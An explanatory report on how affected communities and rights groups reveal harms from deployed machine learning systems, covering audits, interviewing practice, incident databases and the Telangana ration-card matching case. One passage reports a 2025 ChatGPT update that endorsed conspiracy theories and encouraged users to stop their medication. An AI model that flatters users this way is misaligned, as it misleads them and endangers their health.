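# How civil society and Global South communities reveal the harms of deployed machine learning systems

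## Background: affected communities, deployed systems and the shortage of independent audits

Machine learning systems are computer programs that find patterns in past data and apply them to new cases. Governments, hospitals, banks and technology companies use them to rank job applicants, flag benefit claims, recognise faces and write or translate text. A deployed system is already in use on real people, many of whom had no part in building it and never chose to deal with it. When it goes wrong, they are often the first to know, and rights groups, neighbours and local professionals do much of the work of showing what happened.

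The affected community of a system consists of the people whose lives its outputs change, whether or not they use it themselves. A loan applicant belongs to it without ever seeing the bank's software. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, use the near-identical term "affected population", and for a chatbot they would include the families of its users. As for harm, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, reviewed 172 papers and frameworks and settled on a definition that begins with experience: harms are the bad things people live through because someone put a system to work in the world. They sort them into five types:

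- representational harms, such as demeaning portrayals of a group
- allocative harms, such as a lost benefit or job
- quality-of-service harms, where a product works worse for some people than for others
- interpersonal harms, such as harassment
- harms to society at large, such as deeper inequality

On this definition a laboratory error rate cannot settle whether a system does harm. Somebody has to find out what happened to the people.

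### Why developers miss failures that residents can see

Suppose a ministry pays a heating subsidy once per household and buys software to catch double claims. The developers work in the capital, where every flat has a number, and the software does well when they test it on records from there. In one hill district, the houses have no numbers, so people give the nearest landmark as their address. Forty families write "by the old mill". The software counts them as one household, and the ministry pays one family and refuses the other thirty-nine. The developers could not have found this error in their tests because none of the test records had addresses like these. Differences in names, languages and customs cause the same kind of error. For example, a program designed for people with surnames will make mistakes where people have only one name.

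One of the thirty-nine, a widow, tells the neighbourhood association what happened to her. She has suffered a wrongful exclusion, the refusal of a benefit to which she is entitled. Her description of her dealings with the system and what followed is an account, which researchers also call a story, testimony or lived experience. The association is a civil society organisation, a group that is neither government nor business, such as a union, a helpline or a rights group. The postman, who knows that "by the old mill" covers a whole hillside, is a domain expert, someone with working knowledge of the field or place where a system is used. In other settings, the domain expert might be a nurse, a fact-checker or a welfare adviser. The widow and the postman can see that the system is wrong without understanding its software, but they cannot tell from her case alone how many others it has harmed.

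Deployed systems can fail people who are missing from the data used to test them. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, describe a child-welfare model in Latin America that scored 16- and 17-year-olds every month, although its developers had left that age group out of both training and testing. They also point out that test sets exist mostly in English and a few other well-resourced languages, so a system can pass every test its evaluators can find and still fail people who speak to it in a regional dialect.

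A large budget does not solve the problem either. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon reported that it was endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. The company had not caught this beforehand and withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues think luck played a part, because the failure affected all sorts of users and made for funny or alarming posts, so complaints spread fast. Complaints about a fault that affects a few hundred families in the hills would not spread this way.

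### "Built elsewhere" and the term Global South

In the invented case, the developers lived in the same country as the people they failed. "Built elsewhere" can mean built on another continent or by a contractor across town who has never queued at the welfare office. Both kinds of distance leave gaps in what developers know, and distance across borders adds a legal difficulty. Galdon Clavell and Magaard observe that when the documentation, the training process and the affected children are in three different jurisdictions, each party can truthfully say that the duty to answer belongs to someone else.

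Much of the writing on this subject uses "Global South" as shorthand for Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and much of Asia. The term is convenient and contested. Radiya-Dixit and Christin (2025), in *Same Stereotypes, Different Term?*, trace it to the American activist Carl Oglesby, who used it in 1969 in an essay against the Vietnam War. It spread from the 1980s as a politer substitute for "Third World" and "developing countries". They interviewed 20 scholars and practitioners of AI ethics and heard four complaints:

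- The term lumps together countries with very different power. A South African interviewee remarked that China's Global South and South Africa's are not the same.
- It serves as a polite word for backward in technology and regulation.
- It suggests that people there do not know how to use technology.
- It pictures technology flowing one way, from rich countries to buyers elsewhere.

The complaint about ignorance bears on how people assign blame for harm. A Brazilian interviewee recalled that after police use of facial recognition at a New Year celebration in Copacabana led to unlawful arrests, the media said Brazilians had used the tool badly and should learn from American police. The media did not criticize the tool itself or the decision to use it.

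Southern countries also build and export technology, so the picture of it flowing only from North to South is inaccurate. Radiya-Dixit and Christin cite earlier work that discusses Facebook's role in Myanmar, a case of technology designed in the North, alongside India's Aadhaar identity database and China's export of surveillance equipment to other Southern countries. Some writers prefer "Majority World" or "Global Majority", though one interviewee had mostly heard "Global Majority" from scholars who had moved to the North. Many of the 20 interviewees still use "Global South" because funders and journals expect it. All 20 spoke English and 15 held doctorates, so the interviews are weak evidence of what residents of these places call themselves. Radiya-Dixit and Christin propose naming the country, district or community wherever possible.

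### Participation before and after deployment

Participatory design, which brings affected people into technical decisions, grew out of Scandinavian labour movements, and AI developers have since adapted it with interviews, workshops and storyboards. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reviewed 80 such projects and found that 3 involved community members throughout. Sixty-eight asked people about their preferences or values, and 57 of those asked only once. None let participants conclude that AI was the wrong answer, because each began as an AI project. Critics call it participation-washing when a project is presented as participatory but the people consulted have no real influence or are exploited.

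Even a careful process can leave affected people's objections out of the official record. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a tool that scores families referred to child-protection workers. The county went through competitive procurement, an outside ethical review and two evaluations over four years, and presented this process as a model of responsible practice. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), a study of the official documents, reports that families appear in them as data subjects. It also reports that the documents don't show the county receiving, considering or rejecting a challenge that researchers had recorded among affected families in 2019.

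Researchers have paid less attention to what happens once a system is running. Dai and colleagues find that research on methods for "democratic" AI deals almost exclusively with development. *Co-Producing AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) concludes that experts usually keep control of deployment and what follows it. *The urban right to AI* (2026) adds that participatory projects rarely include a right to contest decisions or to audit. The last two papers draw on several of the same earlier studies, so their findings are not fully independent.

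The evidence from the broadest count, *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), is less clear-cut. *Voices in the Loop* coded 131 participatory projects by the stages at which people took part, and a project could count under several stages. People took part in problem formulation in 85 projects, governance in 72, evaluation in 57 and deployment in 33. People outside the development team therefore do have some say in oversight, at least formally. However, only 6 of the 131 projects were participatory audits, and half of all the projects were in North America or Europe. Mushkani searched mainly in English and German and warns that the collection is not a complete count.

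Participation after deployment starts from a consequence, such as a refused claim, a mistaken arrest or a warning that never came. People work backwards from there to a cause, usually without access to the code, the data or the contract. What they can do depends on their position relative to the system. Dai and colleagues call a company that collects reports about its own system a first party. It knows what it changed and when, and it can make repairs, but it can also ignore the reports. A hospital that has bought a system is a second party, which can press the vendor and change how its staff use the product. A nonprofit or government agency examining someone else's system is a third party. It sees little beyond what people report and cannot fix the system itself, and its leverage comes from the press and the law. Civil society organisations are nearly always third parties.

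Dai and colleagues also argue for this late participation on political grounds. Citizens, they say, consent to a government continuously, through their power to object to what it does. Giving people a say in the design of an AI system but no later means of objecting would be like holding an election with no right to complain afterwards. The weakness of the approach is that by the time an association has evidence, somebody has already gone without heating.

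### How few audits exist

The most thorough evidence about a deployed system usually comes from an audit. Galdon Clavell and Magaard define an audit narrowly as a structured, independent assessment of one specific system, in use or nearly so, that examines its training data, behaviour or impacts and produces documented findings. Investigative journalism, advocacy, policy mapping and rankings of countries' readiness for AI are useful but do not count as audits.

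A review of ten years of published work on machine learning systems in use in Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia found fewer than twenty independent audits and assessments, or ten to fifteen on the strictest definition. These are concentrated in India and a few Latin American countries. The review found no fully published audit in Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. For comparison, it cites a 2024 British government study that identified 524 firms selling AI assurance (testing and checking services) in the United Kingdom.

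The total is approximate. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe eight cases as audits, and two of those eight reports have never been published. Counting every lighter assessment separately would raise the total above twenty, though it would stay in the tens, since a Chilean university group has examined more than a dozen public-sector models and their own organisation has examined thirteen systems in Africa and Asia Pacific. Both authors have an interest in demand for audits, because they write for the Eticas Foundation, whose commercial sister organisation sells them. Galdon Clavell also presides over an international association of algorithmic auditors.

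Researchers without that commercial stake have found a similar imbalance in a neighbouring field. In *WEIRD Audits?*, Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024) reviewed 176 academic audits of online platforms such as search engines and video sites. One hundred covered the United States, and three-quarters dealt explicitly with English-language content. None covered Hindi, which has some 609 million speakers. Anyone with an internet connection can test a public search engine, so lack of access cannot explain the pattern. The review drew on English-language papers, but trial searches in six other languages found no further empirical audits.

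Deployed systems far outnumber the handful of audits. *Algorithmic Discrimination in Latin American Welfare States* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2024) cites Smart's figure of 234 documented public-sector algorithms in Latin America. Newer inventories are much longer. *Informe de Repositorios* (2025), from the Sistemas de Algoritmos Públicos project at the Universidad de los Andes in Colombia, listed 735 AI systems in 25 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean, and the project has since listed more than 1,000 in 27 countries. Not all of these systems make decisions about people. The project's *Repositories Report* (2025) counts 256 that deal directly with citizens, and 54% of all the systems it lists handle personal data. Even those 256 systems, from a single region, would far outnumber the audits.

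An inventory of government algorithms lists only the systems that governments disclose. Chile's transparency council, the Consejo para la Transparencia, asked public bodies about automated decision systems for its *Evaluación de Transparencia Algorítmica* (2026). Nine said they had them, but six of those nine had not set up the algorithmic transparency section that the council recommends. Chile is not unusual. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries and found that fewer than one in five require disclosure of the government's own algorithms and only 28 have independent oversight bodies.

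Galdon Clavell and Magaard attribute the shortage of independent audits more to a lack of money and obligation than to a lack of skill, and they want funders to require evaluation. Their own projects were small and cheap, which partly supports their view. But each project existed because a development bank, an aid agency or a United Nations programme paid for it, and in several cases the sponsor also helped them get access to the files. An audit is harder for an association that has a widow's refusal letter but no invitation or sponsor.

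### Evidence of harm and adaptation work

People outside the development team contribute in two ways. First, they provide evidence of harm: accounts, counts, tests and documents that show what a system did and to whom. The association in the hills provides such evidence when it collects the thirty-nine refusals and takes them to the ministry.

The other is adaptation work, the effort that users, local staff and organisations put in to make a system built elsewhere usable where they are. Suppose the postman, unpaid, starts giving every house on the hillside a number and helps each family fill in the form again, and the claims go through. The developers may never learn that the software works only because of his help, since from the capital they see only that the refusals have stopped. Some researchers use the term "alignment debt" for the burden placed on users when a system doesn't fit their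 circumstances. Adaptation work can therefore hide failures that would otherwise show up as evidence of harm, and an evaluator who looks only at complaints and error rates will miss them.

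## Collecting and checking people's accounts of harm

The widow in the hill district has a refusal letter and remembers clearly what the clerk told her. Before the neighbourhood association can use this evidence to challenge the ministry, someone has to interview her, check her account and record it so that it can be compared with other cases. Amnesty International's *Algorithmic Accountability Toolkit* (December 2025) is a guide to this work for rights groups, journalists and community organisations. It draws on three years of investigations into government systems, including welfare systems in Denmark and Serbia. It mostly offers principles, so users still have to write their own questions and consent forms.

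Amnesty International gives several reasons for putting people's stories at the centre of an investigation. Readers can follow a story without knowing technical language. Researchers who look only at the software can lose sight of what it did to people, and of the money and politics behind the decision to use it. They also weaken affected people's power to challenge the system, and they can give the impression that a technical fix would be enough. But even if a vendor reduces the errors its facial recognition product makes on darker skin, the police can go on pointing the cameras at the same neighbourhoods. Stories may still be wrong, and Amnesty International wants investigators to study the software and its paperwork as well, wherever they can get them.

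### Asking local groups first

An outside researcher's first job is to find out whether anyone local wants the research. Amnesty International advises researchers to ask whether they are the right people to do it, to check that nobody nearby is already doing it, and to let a local organisation lead if one has the time and money. In Serbia, the rights group A11 Initiative and others in the country asked Amnesty to help investigate the Social Card law, which in March 2022 brought automation into decisions about who qualifies for social assistance.

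Local groups have reason to be wary of such projects, and researchers who ask permission should be prepared for a refusal. Osama Manzar, who founded the Digital Empowerment Foundation in India, complains in the Centre for Development Policy and Practice's *The Platform Question* (2025) that outsiders increasingly treat civil society organisations as a way to extract community data, and approach them mostly for endorsements. Manzar gives no figures, but speaks from experience, having run such an organisation since 2002.

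Local groups may also want something different from what the researcher plans. *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists* (Katell, Dailey and colleagues, 2019) describes a project in a large American city that began as a guide for government employees. A civil rights organisation working with the researchers persuaded them to write it for community organisers instead. Amnesty International says communities should have a decisive say in a project's goals, through the groups that represent them. It also says that a small organisation may not need a long investigation, and might do better to campaign and leave the research to a partner.

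### Reaching people and obtaining consent

People are more likely to talk to a stranger if someone they trust, such as a union, legal caseworker, disability group or social worker, makes the introduction. But each of these knows only its own members or clients. Amnesty International therefore recommends talking to as many communities as possible before deciding who is harmed, and then interviewing people of different ages, classes, ethnic groups and disabilities, with interpreters where necessary. In Serbia, many people who depend on social assistance have trouble reading, so an online form would have missed some of the people with the most to report.

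Consent should cover each use of the account separately. The toolkit advises that before an organisation helps someone ask an agency for their personal data, that person should understand what the request is, what making it involves and that the research team will see the reply. An interviewer can likewise ask for each permission separately. The widow might agree to be recorded and to let a lawyer hear the recording, but refuse to be named in a newspaper.

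She must also be able to change her mind, and the interviewer should explain that the association can delete a recording or take her out of a draft but cannot recall a printed report. The association should therefore give her a deadline for deciding, show her the text before then, and name someone other than the interviewer whom she can tell. If the association is also helping her to appeal, it must tell her that the help will continue whatever she decides. Otherwise she may say yes because she needs the heating money.

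### Conducting the interview

Amnesty International asks for trauma-informed interviews, in which the interviewer allows for the possibility that the person has lived through or witnessed something terrible and adapts the conversation to that. In practice, this means letting people choose the place and bring a companion, telling them beforehand what the questions will be about, and stopping when they want to. Before the first interview, the team should know where it can refer someone who needs a doctor, a counsellor or a lawyer. The approach also takes the interviewer's own well-being into account.

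Open questions are kinder and produce better evidence. Asking the widow "What happened when you went to the office?" rather than "Did the computer refuse you?" lets her describe what she saw and heard instead of agreeing with a theory. The interviewer can then go back over the dates, the papers and the people involved. Plain language also matters. Katell and colleagues found that the technical descriptions their data scientists preferred easily overwhelmed community participants.

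The interviewer should not expect her to know whether software played any part. Officials may not know either, and a clerk who says the office doesn't use algorithms may be sincerely mistaken. In earlier research on Seattle's surveillance law, members of the same team found that the city staff who carried it out did not consider any of their surveillance technologies algorithmic, although several used machine learning, including facial recognition.

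### Protecting people from reprisals

Fear of reprisals keeps some people from speaking publicly. A widow whose claim was refused, for example, will need the same ministry to decide her next one. Amnesty International tells investigators to assess the danger with local partners, who know it best. They have to do this before contacting the authorities, because in some countries even a request for information can put people at risk by revealing the investigation. If the team cannot reduce a serious risk, it should drop the project.

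Removing a person's name often gives too little protection. In a settlement of forty families, "a widow of seventy who lives by the old mill" is enough to identify her. The association can keep names in a separate file from the accounts, leave out details unnecessary to the argument, or publish only what several families have in common. Investigators also face risks. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) note in *AI auditing* that auditors without a contract with the company they examine usually lack legal protection, and can face retaliation from the company and attacks on their methods.

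### Checking documents and keeping comparable records

Amnesty International suggests asking people for copies of the official letters they received, since these sometimes show that an automated system was involved. A bank statement can confirm the month a payment stopped, and a neighbour may remember the person's visit to the office. The interviewer should note whether each part of the account is supported by a document, by a second witness or only by the person's word. People often get dates wrong when describing a bad year, so a wrong date does not discredit the rest of the account. It still needs correcting before publication, because the ministry concerned will look for such errors.

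Every record should have the same fields:

- the benefit or service, and the date of the decision
- the reason given, in the exact words of the letter
- names, addresses and household details as they appear on each document
- what the decision cost in money, time, debt or health
- which officials the person dealt with, and what they said they could change
- what the documents confirm
- what the person has agreed to

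Comparing these fields across accounts can reveal a cause that no single person could have seen. Suppose the association's thirty-nine refused families differ in size, age and income, but all have "by the old mill" in the address field. A fortieth family has the same address and got its money, which suggests that the software treated all forty as one household. The association can see this only because it recorded more than hardship and also interviewed a family that was paid. If it later obtains documents about the system, it can check whether the data fields the software uses fit this pattern.

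### What a single account can prove

One confirmed account proves that a failure happens. If the ministry says its software never refuses an eligible household, the widow's case alone disproves it. An account can also establish the harm that followed, such as the months without heating, the loan from a cousin and the bus fares to the capital.

Some accounts, especially those from domain experts, also show how the failure came about. A social worker in Serbia told Amnesty International that before the Social Card registry existed, social workers knew that some official data about Roma and other marginalised families was out of date. If the records listed several cars for a person in extreme poverty, social workers understood that the owner had sold them for scrap or that they no longer existed, and did not count them as wealth. The registry combines such records automatically and makes no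 allowance for these circumstances. A family's account can prove that the cars are gone, but it took the social worker to explain why the outdated records had mattered less before. Likewise, Bismillah Bee, a widow in the Indian state of Telangana, could say that her husband had never owned a car, but it took official records to show that the welfare system had confused him with someone else.

Individual accounts cannot establish how often a failure happens. If 40 families applied, 39 confirmed refusals could mean that the software fails nearly everyone, but if 40,000 applied, the same number could mean that it fails about one in a thousand.

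People usually cannot tell from their own experience whether a system or an official was responsible. Amnesty International's research in Denmark found that data-driven fraud detection accounted for only 30% of the benefit authority's fraud investigations. People also came under suspicion through municipal checks, reports from the police and tax authorities, and anonymous tips. A Danish claimant who knew only that she was under investigation would therefore probably be wrong to blame the algorithm. Without a document showing how the authority chose her, she can accurately report only that it investigated her.

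In a well-known example from September 2011, Safiya Noble, an American scholar of information, searched Google for "black girls" and saved the first page of results, which was dominated by pornography. Noble later published the screenshot in the book *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), by which time Google had changed the results. The screenshot proved that Google had returned this page to one person on one day, but it could not show how many people saw something similar, or whether the cause was the ranking formula, what other users clicked on, or the efforts of pornographic sites to rank highly. Any reader could run the same search, which was a great advantage. Nobody can check the widow's claim that way, so her case depends far more on documents.

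Researchers disagree about whether people's experiences can form part of an audit. Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, reviewed 62 audits of public-facing algorithms and excluded nine studies of how people experience such systems, on the grounds that they examined human behaviour and not the machine's. Birhane and colleagues use a wider definition, under which a study that held workshops with families and front-line workers about child-welfare algorithms counts as an audit of the "ecosystem" around the software. Bandy's exclusion makes sense for investigating what a program does with a given input, but it leaves out much of what an investigator needs to know if harm means what people experience.

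### Do chosen stories mislead?

A campaigning organisation has a strong incentive to publish the worst case it can find. The people who come forward are also unrepresentative, since those whose claims were approved have no reason to call a helpline. A reader who sees one vivid injustice may conclude that the whole system works badly, when it might make fewer mistakes than the clerks it replaced. Amnesty International says openly that it wants its research to bring about change, so sceptics can reasonably ask how it chooses its examples.

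The selection can also make a problem look smaller than it is. People who cannot read the letter, who fear the authorities or who assume that the refusal was their own fault will not come forward either, and they may be the worst affected. A collection of accounts might therefore overstate or understate a problem, and it is impossible to tell which from the accounts alone.

Accounts are useful before anyone has measured anything, because they help investigators decide where to measure. Birhane and colleagues describe a typical audit as starting with "harms discovery", in which the auditors work out which system to examine, whom it may be hurting and what to measure. Direct reports from affected people are one way to do this. The auditors then settle on a standard, test the system against it and publicise the result. In the widow's case, they would compare refusal rates in villages with and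 without house numbers. Equal rates would count against the theory about addresses.

This reply works only if somebody then does the measuring, and audits are so scarce that often nobody does. It also covers only the harms that people notice. If an advertising system never shows a woman a job advert, she has nothing to report. Bandy's review includes 12 audits of advertising algorithms, some of which exposed discrimination. Such research has to start from a suspicion and a test. An organisation can at least answer the charge of cherry-picking by keeping every account it collects, including those that weaken its case, and by publishing how many it collected and how it chose the ones in its report.

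### Disbelief and the strain of repetition

Some witnesses are disbelieved before anyone looks at their evidence. Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) uses the term "testimonial injustice" for cases in which prejudice leads a listener to give someone's word less credit than it deserves. A database makes this worse, because officials tend to believe its records over the person who disputes them. When critics challenged the accuracy of the data behind Serbia's Social Card, the Ministry of Labour insisted on its right to use "true and accurate data". Ordinary software has caused serious harm in the same way. British courts relied on figures from a faulty accounting program, Horizon, to convict hundreds of people who ran local post offices, although many of them had said that the figures were wrong.

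Taking witnesses seriously means checking the official record as carefully as their accounts, not accepting everything they say. Investigators need to find out who entered the information, when it was last updated, and whether anyone has visited the witness's home. An investigator who demands three documents from a widow and none from the ministry is already favoring the ministry.

People who get a hearing often have to tell their story many times. The same person may tell it to an association, a reporter, a lawyer, an appeals panel and a visiting researcher, each of whom asks for proof again. One thorough interview, shared with the person's permission, can prevent much of this repetition, since later interviewers can ask only about what is missing. Someone may still need to come forward even when there is statistical evidence of harm. In Sweden, journalists published evidence that a benefit-fraud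 algorithm disproportionately flagged women, people on low incomes and people with foreign backgrounds, yet the discrimination ombudsman still put out an open call for a suitable individual case to challenge it. Anyone who comes forward should know beforehand how long the process may take.

### Group workshops in the Philippines

A workshop can cover more ground than a series of interviews and requires less of each person. The Foundation for Media Alternatives, a digital rights group in the Philippines, held two workshops in 2026 and published a map of AI risks on 30 October. According to the foundation's *Who Bears the Cost?* (2026), the first workshop, on 28 July, brought together academics, journalists, lawyers, researchers, rights advocates and people from the outsourcing industry, which handles customer service and office work for other companies. The second, on 23 September, added health,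 the environment and the creative industries.

*A civil society map of AI risks in the Philippines* (2026), a summary on the news site anoni.net, reports that each group discussed how AI affects its own sector, who gains and loses, what incidents its members had seen and which existing laws might help. Each group then placed the risks on a grid according to how likely and how severe its members thought they were. The groups identified job losses and heavier workloads as the most widespread risks. Disinformation, surveillance of activists, AI-generated child sexual abuse material and gender-based violence carried out through technology all rated high for both likelihood and severity.

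The grid records participants' judgements, so "likely" is not a measured frequency. The published map does not give the number of participants. Each group set its own ratings, so a "high" from one group may not equal a "high" from another. The foundation states that the risks reflect only participants' views and that the recommendations are not a consensus. It also left some disagreements unresolved. Some members of the environment group saw no need to compete with neighbouring countries for data centres, while others thought that publicly audited ones could help the country industrialise.

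According to the workshop report, one outsourcing company dismissed an estimated 1,500 employees, reportedly in connection with AI-driven survey and monitoring functions. Both the number and the cause are uncertain, and a workshop alone can't confirm them. Someone would have to interview the dismissed workers, read their dismissal letters and find out whether the company introduced the software before it cut the jobs.

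Workshops are better than interviews at finding gaps in policy. The foundation compared seven AI bills before the House of Representatives and found that their "high-risk" categories did not yet reflect the harms participants had documented. It wants the law to name, among others, systems that grade students and workers or reject applications for jobs, loans and services. A few interviews could hardly have supported such a broad list. Workshops also suit harms with no single victim, such as a data centre's demand for water, and people can contribute without describing painful experiences in front of strangers. Anyone who needs to describe such an experience should have a private interview.

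### Public incident databases

Incident databases collect cases from all over the world. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone and gathers published reports, mostly news stories, about alleged harms and near misses involving AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members are mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in the news. An association can search such collections for similar failures elsewhere, perhaps of the same product. A case from abroad may persuade a journalist or an official to look into the widow's case.

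The contents of these databases depend on press coverage. If no reporter visits the hill district, its thirty-nine refusals will not appear, and both the editors and the software may miss a story in a small local language. Urman and colleagues found that academic audits lean strongly towards English and the United States, and a collection built from news can have the same bias. A low count for a country in the Global South therefore does not show that little has gone wrong there. Entries also tend to lack details that a careful interviewer collects, such as the wording of the refusal or the name as it appeared in the file.

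A local organisation can test a public database's coverage by looking up twenty AI-related cases it has already confirmed. If only three appear, the database is missing most of the cases the organisation knows about, and probably others it doesn't. The test requires a local record, which some groups have kept for years. The Foundation for Media Alternatives has documented 738 cases of technology-facilitated gender-based violence in the Philippines since 2012, using sources that include media reports and online correspondence. Many of these cases may not involve AI, and the register is incomplete, as the international databases are. But it can include people who wrote in and whose cases never made the news. An organisation would have to go back to these people for permission before passing their cases to a public database, because they may have agreed only to a confidential record and not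 to a permanent entry that anyone can search.

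## Estimating how common a harm is: the Telangana welfare system

People who collect accounts of harm can rarely find official figures to compare them with. The case of Bismillah Bee, a widow in Telangana, is an exception. Officials in Hyderabad, the state capital, refused her family subsidised food because a welfare system confused her husband with a man who owned a car. A lawsuit over cases like hers led the Supreme Court of India to order a recheck of cancelled ration cards, and the state reported some results. Both critics and defenders of the system have quoted percentages, but none of these figures shows how often the system is wrong.

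### How Telangana decides who gets cheap rice

The Indian company Posidex Technologies built the system, called Samagra Vedika, for the state in 2016. The Hyderabad police used it first, to build profiles of people of interest. The state's food programme began a pilot the same year, and most of the state's welfare schemes had joined by 2018. The software searches as many as 30 government databases and combines the records it finds into a profile of each resident. The fullest public account of its effects is the Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024), an investigation by Indian journalists and Al Jazeera.

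To buy subsidised grain, a family needs a food security card, usually called a ration card. The family must earn less than 150,000 rupees a year in the countryside or 200,000 in a town (about $1,800 and $2,400). It is disqualified if it owns a four-wheeled vehicle or a business, or if a member has a regular job. If Samagra Vedika finds a record that conflicts with one of these rules, it tags the applicant as ineligible. Officials may overrule the tag, but they must give reasons and evidence.

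Bee lives with 12 relatives in a three-room house and peels garlic for a local business. Her husband, Syed Ali, pulled a rickshaw until he fell ill with mouth cancer, and he died in 2021. Their card had entitled the couple to up to 12 kilograms of rice a month at one rupee a kilogram. The market price was about 40 rupees, so losing the card cost them up to 468 rupees a month. The state cancelled the card in 2016, the system's pilot year. It left her application for a new one undecided for four years, then rejected it in 2021 because the family supposedly owned a car. The false match explains the rejection, but the published evidence does not establish what caused the cancellation.

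### How the software confused two men

Entity resolution is the use of software to decide whether records in different databases refer to the same person. A simple program would link two records only if the names were identical, but Telangana's databases spell names and addresses in many ways and have no identity number common to them all. Amnesty International, which tried and failed to audit the software, describes the three usual steps in a technical explainer:

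1. Blocking: the program cleans the records and sorts them into groups that look alike, then compares records only within a group. Telangana had more than 380 million records, and comparing each with every other would take about 72 quadrillion comparisons.
2. Matching: the program gives each pair a score for how similar the two records are, and uses it to judge whether they describe the same person.
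3. Clustering: the program joins all the records it has matched into one profile.

Neither the state nor the company has published the software's design. Judging from a presentation the state gave to the World Bank, it compares names and addresses, plus dates of birth, phone numbers and fathers' names where a database has them.

In Bee's case, the software treated Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, and Syed Hyder Ali, who had a car registered in his name, as the same person. It added the car to Syed Ali's profile. The names they share, Syed and Ali, are both common in Hyderabad, so the match was weak evidence that they were one man. A date of birth or a father's name might have distinguished them, if both records had included one.

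### The trade-off between two kinds of error

The program needs a threshold, a score above which it treats two records as a match. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the two men's records score 0.82. With a threshold of 0.80, the program would wrongly record Syed Ali as a car owner. Raising the threshold to 0.85 would prevent that error, but the program would then miss some real car owners, such as a man whose ration record has "Mohammed" where his vehicle registration has "Md".

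Syed Ali's tag is a false positive, because the system flagged an eligible family as ineligible. Approving the real car owner would be a false negative. With a matching threshold of zero, every record matches every other and the software refuses everyone, while with an infinitely high threshold, nothing matches and it refuses no one. Better data can reduce both kinds of error, but with the same data and scoring method, moving the threshold to reduce one risks increasing the other.

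Engineers often choose a threshold by putting a price on each kind of error and looking for the lowest total:

total cost = (false positives × cost of each) + (false negatives × cost of each)

The threshold depends on whose losses the engineers count. A false negative costs the state a subsidy, while a family wrongly flagged by a false positive loses its food and the state's accounts show a saving. If engineers count only public money, the formula will tend to give a low threshold and many wrongful exclusions. Amnesty International suspects that there is pressure towards a low threshold in Telangana, because the state's presentation to the World Bank put financial savings first and mentioned false accusations of fraud only much later. The presentation is evidence of the state's priorities, but the threshold remains secret.

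### From one family to the Supreme Court

In June 2021 the state decided to send revenue inspectors to verify 497,000 pending applications, according to Telangana Today's *Telangana govt to begin processing of pending ration card applications* (2021). Bee says nobody visited her. A Hyderabad non-profit, the Association for Socio-Economic Empowerment of the Marginalised (ASEEM), helped her find the car's registration number and then its real owner. This disproved the match without access to the software.

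The officials accepted that the algorithm had made an error, but then refused her a card again, saying that the family's income was over the limit. The Pulitzer Center reports that this was also untrue.

S.Q. Masood, an activist who works with ASEEM, had meanwhile gone to court on behalf of the excluded families. The petition listed about ten cases. In at least six of them, officials had refused other women without giving a reason or for a false one, such as that they owned a car. The Telangana High Court dismissed the petition in March 2021 on the ground that the government had lifted the pandemic lockdown. Masood appealed.

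On 27 April 2022, in *S Q Masood versus State of Telangana*, two judges of the Supreme Court of India ordered the state to make field checks of all the ration cards it had cancelled under central government directives of 2016. They also told it to consider cardholders' complaints without undue delay and required its most senior civil servant to explain what checks it had made before cancelling the cards. The News Minute reported that Masood's lawyer had argued that the state cancelled cards on the basis of a computer algorithm. The written order does not mention an algorithm and covers every card cancelled under the directives, whatever the cause. This broad scope helped the families, but it meant the recheck was not a test of the software.

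The journalists visited three of the families in the petition and confirmed that Samagra Vedika had wrongly tagged all three. But the people behind the petition had chosen the cases, so they can't be used to estimate the system's error rate.

### What the recheck figures measure

The latest public figures run to July 2022. By then the state had received 491,899 applications for verification, processed 205,734 of them and approved 15,471.

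| Calculation | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 15,471 approved ÷ 205,734 processed | 7.5% | Share of processed applications that the state approved |
| 7.5% × 491,899 received | about 37,000 | Approvals to expect if the unprocessed applications resemble the processed ones |
| 15,471 approved ÷ 1.9 million cancelled | 0.8% | Approvals by July 2022 as a share of all cancelled cards |

The projection of 37,000 is uncertain because 286,165 applications were still pending. If the state had approved none of them, the final rate would have been 3.1%, and if it had approved them all, 61%. Neither extreme is likely, but if officials dealt with the best-documented cases first, 7.5% is too high for the rest.

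The number of cancelled cards is also uncertain, though this matters less. The court's order gives 1.9 million, while reports of the same hearing give 2.1 million (Deccan Herald) and nearly 2.2 million (Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court seeks report from Telangana Chief Secretary*). Using the largest total lowers the share only from 0.8% to 0.7%.

Whether we count cards or people makes a bigger difference. The Reporters' Collective, whose journalists investigated the system, wrote that over 15,000 people had wrongly lost food. But each card covers a household, now 3.2 people on average in Telangana, so 15,471 cards would cover about 50,000 people.

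For four reasons, the figures do not support the Pulitzer Center article's conclusion that officials wrongfully rejected at least 7.5% of the cards and that the margin of error is therefore much higher than the state admits.

Families chose whether to apply for verification, and about 1.4 million cancelled cards had no application. Families that no longer qualified had little reason to apply, which would make 7.5% too high for cancelled cards as a whole. But the state had cancelled the cards without notice, and some eligible families may never have heard of the recheck, which would make 0.8% too low.

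Some of the cancellations were unrelated to the software. The state cancelled 1.86 million cards between 2014 and 2019, but Samagra Vedika did not exist until 2016 and began in the food programme as a pilot. A minister said in The News Minute's *Telangana govt to issue new ration cards to all eligible families* that the state also revoked 246,000 cards after their holders returned to Andhra Pradesh, which Telangana separated from in 2014. If the 1.9 million include such cards, a test of the software's matching should exclude them, even though they count as cancellations.

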